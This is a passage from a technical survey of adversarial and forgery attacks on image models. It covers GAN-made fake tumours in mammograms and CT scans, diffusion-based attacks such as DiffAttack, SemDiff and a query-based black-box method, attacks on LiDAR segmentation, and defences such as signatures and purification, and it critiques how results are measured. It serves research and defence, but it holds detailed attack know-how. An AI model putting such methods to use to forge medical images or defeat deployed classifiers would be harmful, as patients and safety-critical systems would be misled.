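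At the larger size, the attack changed the diagnosis. An AUC of 0.37 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the radiologists tended to rate images by the class CycleGAN had given them. The preprint reports AUCs of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.60 for the three readers, which seem to show a milder effect. But their average is 0.63, which is one minus 0.37, and both versions give the same average for the original images. The preprint's analysis probably counted a reversed ranking as a correct one, which some statistical software does automatically.

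The radiologists also recognised nearly all of the larger altered images. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the resolution, which made a grid-like pattern from the generator easier to see. But before the second test, the radiologists knew the results of the first, that the images came from CycleGAN, and roughly which flaws to expect. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of image size. Real mammograms are about a hundred times larger than these images.

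### An attack on a diagnostic model

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used larger images and attacked a classifier. They had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The attacked model, a version of the VGG11 network, had an AUC of 0.82 on test images. It was a rather weak detector, missing 30 of 74 cancer images at its normal threshold.

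The training data were unpaired, because the cancer images and the negative images came from different women. Lee and Nishikawa describe the system as a CycleGAN, but Zhou and colleagues' own account of the training includes no cycle. They trained two generators independently, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it, and neither had to reverse the other's changes. Each generator minimised

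$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-D(G(x))}\big) + \frac{\|G(x) - x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's raw score, which is high for real images of the class the generator has to imitate. The second term keeps the output close to the source image. This penalty suits mammograms because a tumour covers only a small part of the picture, so adding one changes few pixels. Before the GAN training began, each generator learned to copy its input with a relative squared error below 0.002.

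The training has no explicit attack loss here either. But the discriminator began as a copy of the attacked classifier with a new final layer, so it started with the features that the classifier uses to recognise cancer. Learning to fool this discriminator probably helped the generators fool the classifier. The attacker needed the classifier's weights to make the copy.

Zhou and colleagues counted only images that the model had originally classified correctly. At 1728 by 1408 pixels, the model's classification changed for 42 of 44 images after the generator removed a cancer (95.5%) and for 209 of 319 after it inserted one (65.5%). Overall, 69.1% changed. At 1024 by 832 pixels, the rates were 88.4% for removal and 66.7% for insertion.

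Some of the removals may have worked only because the generator blurred the image. The generators from the copying stage could have served as a control, since they pass an image through the same network without trying to change the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues do not report how the model classified their copies.

### How well radiologists spotted the fakes

Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 of the larger images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and took the test again with new images. The table also shows the share of real images that each radiologist marked as fake or, in a few cases, "unsure".

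| Reader's experience | Before: fakes spotted | Before: real images doubted | After: fakes spotted | After: real images doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Radiologists spotted 29% to 71% of the fakes, but this headline figure leaves out how often they mistook real images for fakes, which varied widely. The least experienced reader spotted 44% of the fakes and called almost as many real images fake, so this reader was close to guessing. The reader with 12 years of experience spotted fewer fakes but never called a real image fake.

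Zhou and colleagues conclude that the lesson helped the four more experienced readers. The figures support this for only one, the reader who went from 35% to 51% with few false alarms. The reader who went from 51% to 65% mostly became more suspicious of every image.

Higher resolution did not consistently make the fakes easier to spot. Two of the radiologists also took the test with smaller images, at 1024 by 832 pixels. One spotted 61% of the fakes at the smaller size and 29% at the larger size, while the other spotted 31% and 51%. Even the smaller images had more pixels than any that Becker and colleagues used, so the obvious flaws in the earlier study's images probably came from its generator.

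### Right about the picture, wrong about the patient

The definition of an adversarial example relies on people to judge the input correctly. They can judge a stop sign in fog by looking at the picture, but a mammogram is only evidence about the woman's health. If an attacker paints a convincing tumour into a healthy woman's mammogram, a model that reports cancer misdiagnoses her even though it interprets the image correctly.

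If the image content determines the correct answer, a mammogram with signs of cancer added is a picture of cancer, and a model that classifies it as cancer has made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues labelled their altered images this way, and the model's AUC on them was 0.94, higher than its 0.82 on real images. But they took the high score as a sign that the model had been fooled, which makes sense only if the patient's condition determines the correct answer. Measured against that condition, the same ratings would give an AUC of 0.06.

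Under that second standard the model is wrong, but so is a radiologist who takes the painted tumour for a real one. The image still isn't an adversarial example, because people misjudge it too, and it is better described as a forgery. An altered mammogram fits the definition only if it changes the model's answer while radiologists can still diagnose the patient correctly from it.

It is unclear which kind of image Zhou and colleagues produced, because their radiologists judged only whether the images were authentic and gave no diagnoses. Becker and colleagues asked for cancer ratings but had no diagnostic model to compare the ratings with.

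Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, added and removed tumours in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, of people's lungs. CycleGAN could not add realistic cancer to these scans, so they cut out a small block and trained a network to fill the gap. The training pairs came from the scans themselves, because the missing block is the correct answer. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. A screening model was wrong about every altered patient. The model and the radiologists therefore mostly agreed about what the scans showed, although Mirsky and colleagues call this an adversarial attack on the model. Even after being warned about the alterations, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones.

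Later work succeeded in altering small blocks of lung scans with a 3D CycleGAN. In *M3Dsynth* (2023), the manipulation swapped a classifier's scores for malignant and benign nodules.

### Robust models or proof of origin

The right defence depends on the kind of image the attacker makes. If radiologists still see a healthy breast but the model detects a tumour, the model is wrong, and adversarial training may help it rely on the same evidence people use.

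A more robust model cannot solve perfect forgery. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mammograms show real tumours, and an attacker adds equally convincing fake ones to 10 others. Adversarial training would label half of these 20 images "cancer" and half "healthy", though nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The best the model could do is give each a 50% chance of cancer. The hospital would then have to call back 10 healthy women or miss 10 cancers. Perfectly removed tumours are worse, because those images would look like the hundreds of healthy ones.

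Actual forgeries are imperfect, so a separate detector can look for traces of the generator. *HexMIL* (2026) describes a detector that trains on CT scans altered by one type of generator and then has to detect alterations made by other types. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedForge* that general image editors can now also add or remove subtle lesions when given a written instruction, so a detector that works today may miss the traces of newer editors.

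Proof of origin avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the forgery looks. The imaging machine computes a signature from the pixel values and a secret key, and the viewing software later checks it. If anyone has changed the picture in between, the check fails. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports in *Κι όμως το κάνουν!* (2026) that researchers who tested radiologists on AI-generated X-rays have proposed such signatures, along with invisible watermarks.

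The machine has to sign the image before it enters the hospital network. In a test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues secretly connected a device to a CT scanner, intercepted its scans and altered them. If a server further along the network had signed the scans, it would have certified the altered versions as authentic.

### Lesions that appear without an attacker

A valid signature also gives no protection when the hospital's own software adds the tumour. Researchers have used CycleGAN and similar systems to turn one kind of medical scan into another, sometimes for doctors to read. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed that these systems can add or remove tumours without being trained to.

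Cohen and colleagues translated brain scans between two types of magnetic resonance image, called Flair and T1. Half of the Flair training images showed tumours. They trained eleven CycleGANs, raising the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new Flair images and used a classifier to look for tumours in the translated images.

As tumours became more common in the T1 collection, CycleGAN produced more images that the classifier labelled as containing tumours, including translations of healthy brains. When the T1 collection contained no tumours, CycleGAN tended to remove them. The classifier was right only 80% of the time on ordinary test images, so the exact share of translations with tumours is uncertain. But the dataset also contained the true T1 image of every brain, and comparing the translations with these images confirmed that tumours had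 appeared, grown or vanished. Becker and colleagues' attack used a deliberate mismatch between the collections, but in a hospital a mismatch could arise simply because one scanner serves a cancer ward and another serves general patients.

Cohen and colleagues also trained two kinds of model on matched pairs. A conditional GAN changed the diagnosis less often than CycleGAN, but its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. A model without a discriminator, which only minimised the pixel difference from the correct image, was the least biased. It failed mainly when the training images contained no tumours, because it had never learned to generate them.

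Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not make diagnoses from such translations until they can be verified. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra reconstruction loss for the areas that contain important features. Someone would first have to mark those areas in the training images, and the extra loss would not help preserve signs of disease that were left unmarked.

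### Lesion removers and simulators that help detection

Cohen and colleagues do not object to using translated images to train other models. Lee and Nishikawa trained CycleGAN for this purpose on patches of mammograms 2.8 centimetres across. One domain contained healthy tissue and the other contained suspicious lesions. One generator removes lesions and the other, the lesion simulator, adds them.

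In the 2024 study, they used the remover as a highlighter. They overlaid each patch with its lesion-free version and coloured the pixels that differed, so that a lesion stood out while unchanged tissue stayed grey. They then trained one detector on the original patches and one on the highlighted patches, and combined the two scores:

| Detection network | AUC, original patches | AUC, highlighted patches | AUC, both combined |
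|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.914 | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.968 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.973 |

Highlighting clearly helped the simplest network, ResNet18. The three stronger networks improved significantly only when Lee and Nishikawa combined both detectors. Two detectors often do better than one, even if both use the same images, so a fairer baseline would have combined two detectors trained on the original patches. The remover also sometimes erased healthy tissue along with the lesion, and the colouring then directed the detector to the wrong place.

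In *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* (2025), Lee and Nishikawa used both generators to make difficult examples for a form of adversarial training. They added lesions to healthy patches but kept the label "normal", and removed lesions from other patches but kept the label "lesion".

If the forgeries were perfect, these labels would contradict those of the unaltered patches. Lee and Nishikawa argue that the altered patches still contain subtle features of their original class, and their results fit this. They tried CycleGANs from four stages of training and altered different shares of the patches. The detector improved significantly only when the generator was half or three quarters trained and altered part of the training set. When they altered every patch, the detector got worse.

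The best combination raised the AUC of a ResNet18 from 0.870 to 0.901, but 0.901 is probably too high because Lee and Nishikawa chose the best of 24 combinations using the same test images. Tests of the three most promising combinations on two outside datasets give better evidence. On mammograms, the AUC rose from 0.839 to between 0.859 and 0.866, and two of the three gains were significant. On chest X-rays, it rose from 0.964 to 0.974 or 0.975, although the generators had trained only on mammograms.

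Gains of this size are typical. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images and found that adding such images to real training data improved AUC by a median of 4.0%. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones.

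## Diffusion models in place of cycle-consistent GANs

Attacking with CycleGAN requires collecting images from two domains and training two generators and two discriminators. A pretrained diffusion model makes this unnecessary. Stable Diffusion, which is freely available, was trained on a very large number of captioned images, so it can already generate streets, dogs and weather. Its training data paired images with text rather than with other images, so nobody had to photograph the same street in sunshine and in fog.

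*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffAttack the first attack of this kind. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. DiffAttack edits an existing picture by turning it into noise, altering the noise using a signal from a classifier, and turning the result back into a picture.

### Turning a picture into noise and back

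During training, a diffusion model receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, which a decoder later expands into pixels. Let $z_0$ be the latent of the clean picture and $z_t$ the same latent after $t$ steps of added noise. The number $a_t$ describes how much of the original signal remains, and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. If the network predicts the noise $\hat n_t$, its guess at the clean latent is

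$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat n_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

A common sampler, DDIM, mixes this guess with a smaller amount of the predicted noise to get the next, slightly cleaner latent:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\hat n_t$$

A DDIM step contains no randomness, so an attacker can run it in reverse, from picture to noise. This DDIM inversion is approximate because reversing a step exactly would require the noise prediction for $z_t$ before $z_t$ has been computed. The attacker uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. DiffAttack reduces the error by adjusting the embedding of the empty prompt until denoising reproduces the source picture well. *SCA* (2024) aims to preserve the picture's meaning better by inverting the random DDPM sampler instead.

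The attacker also has to decide how far to invert the image toward noise. Diffusion models determine the layout early in denoising and the fine details late. Chen and colleagues found that the image can end up badly distorted if the attack starts from nearly pure noise, while a latent with little noise limits the attack's changes too much. DiffAttack therefore inverts the image only part of the way.

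Diffusion-based attacks can use the signal from the attacked model either after a full denoising run or during it. As *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* explains, SD-NAE backpropagates through all the denoising steps, whereas AdvDiff and VENOM alter the latent during denoising. DiffAttack also backpropagates through all the steps, so each update requires a complete denoising run.

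### A round trip without a cycle loss

Inversion followed by denoising resembles CycleGAN's cycle, since it turns a picture into noise and then back into nearly the same picture. Unlike CycleGAN's cycle, this round trip is not explicitly trained. The two directions nearly cancel because they use the same noise predictor.

The attack also happens at a different stage. In CycleGAN, $F$ has to recover the source from the finished output $G(x)$. In a diffusion attack, the round trip only shows that the latent contains the source before the attacker alters it. No network translates the adversarial picture back, so training doesn't reward the generator for hiding a code for $F$ in the picture, the way CycleGAN's generator did in its street maps. But a good reconstruction is also no evidence of what the altered picture shows.

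Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model removes another source of wrong labels, the discriminator's comparison of outputs with a target collection. Without that comparison, turning cats into dogs to match the collection's proportions does not help the attack.

DiffAttack, SemDiff and the two 2026 attacks described below have no explicit cycle-consistency loss. They rely on a combination of the starting latent, limits on how far it may move, attention maps, and text or class conditions.

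### DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP

DiffAttack searches for the altered latent that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term falls as a substitute classifier becomes more wrong about the decoded picture. The other two use the diffusion model's attention maps. A cross-attention map shows how strongly each part of the picture responds to a word in the prompt, in this case the name of the correct class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}$ is the variance of that map, so lowering it spreads the attention evenly until the diffusion model no longer picks out the object. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as an extra recogniser and expect images that confuse it to also confuse classifiers they can't access.

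A self-attention map shows which parts of a picture resemble each other, and so reflects its layout. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ is the squared difference between the maps of the altered latent and an unaltered copy. It partly replaces the cycle loss, but is mostly insensitive to colours and textures. The transfer term can conflict with this loss, since making the dog hard for people to find is one way to stop the diffusion model from finding it.

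ACA, another attack from 2023, applies PGD to the latent and keeps the latent change within a norm budget, but this does not limit the change in the picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) shows examples in which ACA added a second aircraft to one picture and redrew the scenery around a van, a tank and a motorcyclist.

AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), treats the attack as a sampling problem. It draws images from the product of two distributions:

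$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto e^{-c\,L(C(x),\,y_t)}\; p_{\text{source}}(x)$$

The first factor is large when the attacked model $C$ gives the wrong answer $y_t$. The second comes from a diffusion model that reconstructs the source, and is large for images close to the source. In practice, AdvPP shifts every denoising step slightly towards $y_t$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two factors, so with a large $c$, the preference for $y_t$ can outweigh closeness to the source. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, people noticed the changes made by all three attacks.

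### SemDiff and named attributes

A change to the noisy latent has no obvious meaning. *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu et al., 2025) argues that, as a result, AdvDiff and a similar attack, AdvDiffuser, produce local patterns much like ordinary pixel noise. SemDiff instead changes the deepest layer of the denoising network, where directions correspond to attributes such as "smiling" or "young".

For each attribute, Dai and colleagues train a small network that shifts this layer. Training uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common space. In that space, the change from the original picture to the edited one should point in the same direction as the change from "face" to "smiling face". Another term keeps the edited picture close to the original, and an attack loss favours edits that move the classifier towards the wrong class. Training takes one pass through 1,000 samples.

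The attack then searches for a set of weights $w_i$ that says how much of each attribute to add at each step:

$$\min_{w}\; H(C(\hat x_0), y_t) + \lambda_1 H(A(\hat x_0), y_s) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture, $y_s$ is the intended correct class and $A$ is an auxiliary classifier, as in Song and colleagues' GAN attack. The last term penalises large weights to limit how much the attributes change overall. SemDiff edits only the early denoising steps, which determine the picture's content. Using $\hat x_0$ is important at this stage because the picture itself is still mostly noise. When Dai and colleagues used the noisy picture instead, the success rate on portraits fell from 100% to 65.7%.

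SemDiff starts from random noise, so the closest thing to a source photograph is the image the same noise would have produced without the attack. On four tasks against a ResNet-50 classifier, SemDiff's targeted success rate was between 95.4% and 100%, about the same as AdvDiff's. Song and colleagues' latent search, run with newer GANs, reached 91.7% to 94.7%. SemDiff had the lowest FID on every task, at 26.4 to 29.6, compared with 28.8 to 33.6 for AdvDiff and 38.4 to 47.0 for the GANs. Dai and colleagues give no FID for the GANs' unaltered output, so some of the GANs' disadvantage may come from the generators rather than the attack.

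The labels are doubtful in at least one task. To make a classifier mistake dogs for cats, Dai and colleagues gave SemDiff four attributes: a happy dog, a dog with cat fur, a dog with a cat's short snout and a dog with a cat's pointed ears. "Cat" may be a reasonable label for the resulting images. The auxiliary classifier is supposed to keep them images of dogs, but no people labelled them.

The portrait task, which aimed to have women classified as men, produced a more useful finding. Dai and colleagues also trained attributes without the attack loss and increased one at a time until the classifier failed. This worked in 45.6% of portraits for a strong jawline, 69.3% for bushy eyebrows and 90.6% for "smiling", probably because the last removed the smile. They suspect that men smile less in the training photographs. A tester could follow this up by comparing real portraits of smiling and unsmiling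 women. The version with the attack loss is harder to interpret because its "smiling" attribute may include other changes that fool the classifier.

### Laser scans that mislead segmentation

Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. A range image stores these distances in a grid, with one pixel for each direction. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that label each pixel of such images as road, car, building and so on.

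They used an existing diffusion model that generates a scan from a label map. As in AdvSPADE, the map is both the input and the correct answer. The first half of the 50 denoising steps runs normally, to establish the scene. After each later step, the attack moves the latent in the direction $g_t$ that most increases the segmentation loss:

$$z_{t-1} \leftarrow z_{t-1} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

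Dividing by the length of $g_t$ gives every push the same size $s$, the guidance strength. For each attacked scan, Bouras and colleagues also generated a scan from the same map and noise without the pushes, so any difference between the two comes from the attack. Many of the GAN attacks had no such control.

The table shows how much class overlap fell relative to these unattacked scans, for the network that supplied the gradients (CENet) and for one that did not (RangeNet++). FRID is a version of FID for range images, and lower scores mean that the scans more closely resemble real ones. SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation.

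| Attack | Fall in overlap, CENet | Fall in overlap, RangeNet++ | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, $s=3$ | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, budget 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| FGSM, budget 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

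Stronger guidance does more damage and makes the scans less realistic. Starting earlier has a similar effect. With $s=6$, starting a quarter of the way through instead of halfway increased the drop on RangeNet++ from 40.1% to 51.2% and FRID from 108.6 to 123.2. With $s=10$, waiting until three quarters of the way through reduced FRID from 136.1 to 117.2, but also the drop on RangeNet++ from 58.4% to 36.0%.

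Bouras and colleagues conclude that their attack offers a distinct trade-off and transfers better than SegPGD in some settings. They compare $s=6$ with SegPGD at its smallest budget, but at a budget of 0.016, SegPGD damaged both networks more than the diffusion attack at any strength, and its scans had an FRID close to that of unattacked scans. Based on these results, an attacker who already has a scan would be better off using SegPGD.

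FRID is a questionable measure of realism here because Bouras and colleagues compute it from the internal features of RangeNet++, which is also the network in the transfer test. A high score may mean that a scan looks unrealistic, or only that it confuses RangeNet++. The scans at $s=3$ even scored better than the unattacked ones.

The percentages also start from a very low base. On unattacked generated scans, the average class overlap was only 0.09 for CENet and 0.19 for RangeNet++. Both networks had trained on real scans, and the generated ones may not match their label maps well. Individual classes with a higher base are more informative. At $s=6$, CENet's overlap for cars fell from 0.42 to 0.06 and RangeNet++'s from 0.69 to 0.31. But the attack could also raise the segmentation loss by erasing a car from the scan, which would make the label map wrong, and nobody checked whether this happened.

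### Asking the attacked model during denoising

All the attacks described so far need gradients, either from the attacked model or from a substitute. Chen, Cheng and colleagues query the attacked model instead. They invert each picture over the last five of Stable Diffusion's 20 denoising steps, a setting taken from DiffAttack. At each step, they decode the latent into a picture, feed it to the attacked model and read the output probabilities.

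Let $S(z)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the strongest wrong class. The most effective version of the attack tries $q$ small random changes $u_k$, scaled by $\eta$, and estimates which direction raises $S$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(z+\eta u_k) - S(z)}{\eta}\,u_k$$

The attack then moves every latent value up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of $\hat g$, and continues denoising. The total change at one step cannot exceed 0.1 per value, but changes from different steps can add up. The attack alters the inverted latent once and then again after each of the five steps, so a limit of 60 queries each time allows 360 per picture, and a limit of 120 allows 720.

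The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, eleven ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained ones. DiffAttack, ACA and the later diffusion attack APA-GC relied on transfer from substitute models. The times are for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card.

| Attack | Queries per picture | Accuracy, ordinary models | Accuracy, adversarially trained models | FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
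| None | – | 89.4% | 83.2% | 57.8 | – |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 43.9% | 65.4 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 | 115.3 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 16.5% | 72.0 | 82.9 |
| Query-based | 360 | 21.3% | 15.5% | 59.4 | 10.3 |
| Query-based | 720 | 12.1% | 9.6% | 59.6 | 12.2 |

Some of the remaining errors existed before the attack. Among pictures that the ordinary models classified correctly beforehand, the attack succeeds about 76% of the time with 360 queries and 86% with 720. The comparison with the other three attacks is uneven because they never query the target model.

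Attacks that use the classifier's probabilities have a large advantage over those that see only the predicted class. Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA, which sees only the predicted class, to the same diffusion model. With 360 queries it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9%, compared with 20.8% for their own method, which uses probabilities. With 7,200 queries it did worse, leaving accuracy at 45.2%. The extra queries bring each picture closer to the original but leave it exactly on the boundary between two classes, so the slight shift from rounding to 8-bit colour values returns many pictures to the correct class.

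Two additions also change the prompt. The first steers denoising towards the strongest wrong class. Its stronger setting lowered the ordinary models' accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but raised FID from 59.6 to 67.4. Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can add features of the wrong class to the picture, which would undermine the label. The second searches for a small change to the original prompt's embedding. It hardly affects FID, but it uses up to 61 more queries per step, and the main version of the attack gains more from using those queries on the latent.

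Steering without changing the latent left two test models at 85.2% and 88.8% accuracy. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from small latent changes, which mainly affect fine texture. Chen, Cheng and colleagues used examples and automatic measures, not human labels, to judge how well content was preserved.

### Compression, adversarial training and purification

Dai and colleagues tested SemDiff against four defences. JPEG compression and feature squeezing both remove fine detail, and feature squeezing flags a picture if the classifier's output then changes. SRNet is a detector, which they trained further on images from all the attacks in the test. The fourth defence is an adversarially trained network. The table shows success rates for attacks on ResNet-50 in the task that covers all ImageNet classes:

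| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | JPEG | Feature squeezing | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemDiff | 98.8% | 64.9% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 56.2% |
| AdvDiff | 99.1% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 60.5% | 55.1% |
| Song and colleagues' search, with a newer GAN | 94.7% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% | 52.3% |

JPEG compression halved AdvDiff's success rate, so evidently many of its images depended on fine patterns after all. SemDiff held up better, but its attributes for this task included fog and several kinds of blur, which cause errors even without an attack. Dai and colleagues report no control with ordinary fog or blur.

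Adversarial training did little against the query-based attack. Three of the four defended models are versions of Inception-v3, so they can be compared directly with the ordinary Inception-v3, which was also tested. With 360 queries, the ordinary version kept 10.8% accuracy and the defended versions kept between 12.1% and 15.9%. The defended models were trained to resist small changes to pixels, but the attack isn't restricted to such changes.

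Diffusion models can also be used for defence. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to a suspicious picture and then removes it. Chen and colleagues expected DiffAttack's images to withstand this because they have already been denoised, and they report that DiffAttack outperformed earlier attacks against a range of defences. Their reasoning is plausible, since DiffAttack's search passes through the denoiser and can only use changes that survive it. But DiffPure adds fresh random noise, which DiffAttack's deterministic denoising does not include. The SemDiff paper tested four defences, none of them a diffusion filter. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested only adversarial training, and Bouras and colleagues tested no defences.

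### Compared with trained translators

| Attack | What the attacker has to train | Access to the attacked model | Choice of what changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog attack with CycleGAN | Two generators and two discriminators | Weights | Target collection |
| DiffAttack | Nothing | None, but needs a substitute | Very little |
| SemDiff | A small network for each attribute | Weights | Named attributes |
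| LiDAR attack | Nothing | Weights, or a substitute's | Label map and strength |
| Query-based attack | Nothing | Output probabilities | Very little |

Diffusion-based attacks save data only if someone else has already trained a suitable model. Dai and colleagues suggest that attacks without source images are especially useful in fields such as medicine, where images are scarce and expensive. But the attacker needs a diffusion model that can generate, for example, mammograms, and training one takes many mammograms. Bouras and colleagues could attack laser scans only because a diffusion model for such scans already existed, and training that model had required scans paired with label maps.

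DiffAttack and the query-based attack also have an easier task than an image translator. They change details of a sunny street but not the weather, so the source is easier to preserve. A tester who wants the same street in fog has to specify fog through a prompt or an attribute, and still has to check that the road and the stop sign are there.

Trained GANs are still much faster per image. The CycleGANs that Baresi and colleagues trained for driving tests took 12 milliseconds per image. At that speed, 10,000 images take two minutes, while DiffAttack would need about 51 hours, though the two were timed on different hardware. The diffusion attacks are the better choice for a few hundred images, or when the attacked model changes often and a GAN would need retraining each time.

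Queries follow the same pattern. Kakizaki and Yoshida's black-box attack on face recognition may have used 6.4 million queries to train a generator for one target. The trained generator could then alter any number of faces without further queries. The diffusion attack uses 720 queries per picture, so it reaches that total after about 8,900 pictures.

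## Measuring attack success and realism

Researchers calculate attack success rates in different ways. Some leave out images the model already got wrong, and others include them. Some ask people to confirm the labels, but most copy them from the source images. The attacked model may be an ordinary classifier or a defended one. Each of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

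### How a 90% success rate shrinks

Suppose a researcher translates 1,000 photographs, a classifier gets 900 of the outputs wrong, and the researcher reports a success rate of 90%. But 200 of those errors came from photographs the classifier had already gotten wrong, so the attack caused only 700 new errors among the 800 photographs it first got right. People then look at those 700 outputs and agree with the label copied from the original photograph on 490. The success rate is now 490 out of 800, or 61%.

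The researcher repeats the attack on an adversarially trained classifier:

| | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after the attack | 900 | 620 |
| Already wrong before the attack | 200 | 300 |
| New errors | 700 | 320 |
| New errors where people confirm the label | 490 | 160 |
| Photographs the classifier first got right | 800 | 700 |
| Success rate | 61% | 23% |

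In the second column, people confirm only half of the labels, on the assumption that the attack must change a picture more to fool a stronger model. Some of the remaining errors might occur even without an attack loss, as errors did in Kakizaki and Yoshida's control with plain StarGAN faces.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as wrong. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but a photograph may show several of the objects in ImageNet's list of categories. If a picture labelled "cradle" also contains a teddy bear, a classifier that changes its answer from "cradle" to "teddy bear" has not made a mistake. For their SCOOTER tests, Fazlija and colleagues removed such photographs, along with those that show no listed object, which left 39,394 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.

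Closely related classes cause a similar problem. An ordinary success rate counts mistaking one breed of dog for another the same as mistaking a dog for a sofa, though the first is a much smaller error. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* therefore uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, to give each label a broader category, and counts an attack as successful only if the wrong answer falls outside that category. The paper also warns against using another model, such as CLIP, to check what an image shows, because the test would then be limited to images on which CLIP is reliable.

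### A contest with birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which a defence fails if it confidently misclassifies a single valid image, instead of measuring a success rate. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any image. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half of the prize money, and the rest goes to attackers. To stop a classifier from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

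People have to decide which images are valid because an attacker can submit a picture that resembles nothing in the dataset, which leaves no nearby original from which to copy a label. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that attackers can submit arbitrary images because people label them. At least three judges look at each image. All of them must answer "definitely yes" for either the bird or the bicycle and "definitely no" for the other, and be confident that no other judge would disagree. The object must also be real, fill at least half of the picture and have no part hidden or cut off.

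Under these rules, there can be little dispute about whether a classifier has made an error. But the rules also exclude many pictures that matter in practice, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car, so a classifier could win the prize and still misclassify them.

Brown and colleagues estimate that at most one possible image in $10^{4494}$ lies within 16/255 of an ImageNet test picture, to show how little of the space of images a pixel budget covers. Their assumptions give a far smaller share, about one in $10^{47{,}000}$. We can infer little from either figure about recognisable pictures, since nearly all possible images are noise.

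The contest was to begin after a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Fixed attacks are a weak test, as Brown and colleagues showed with a few lines of code that added random noise to the image and rounded the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1. This "defence" completely stopped both of the warm-up's pixel-based attacks, although the classifier was no better at telling birds from bicycles. One attack follows the boundary between the two classes, which the noise kept shifting. The other estimates a gradient from small changes in the output, which the rounding removed.

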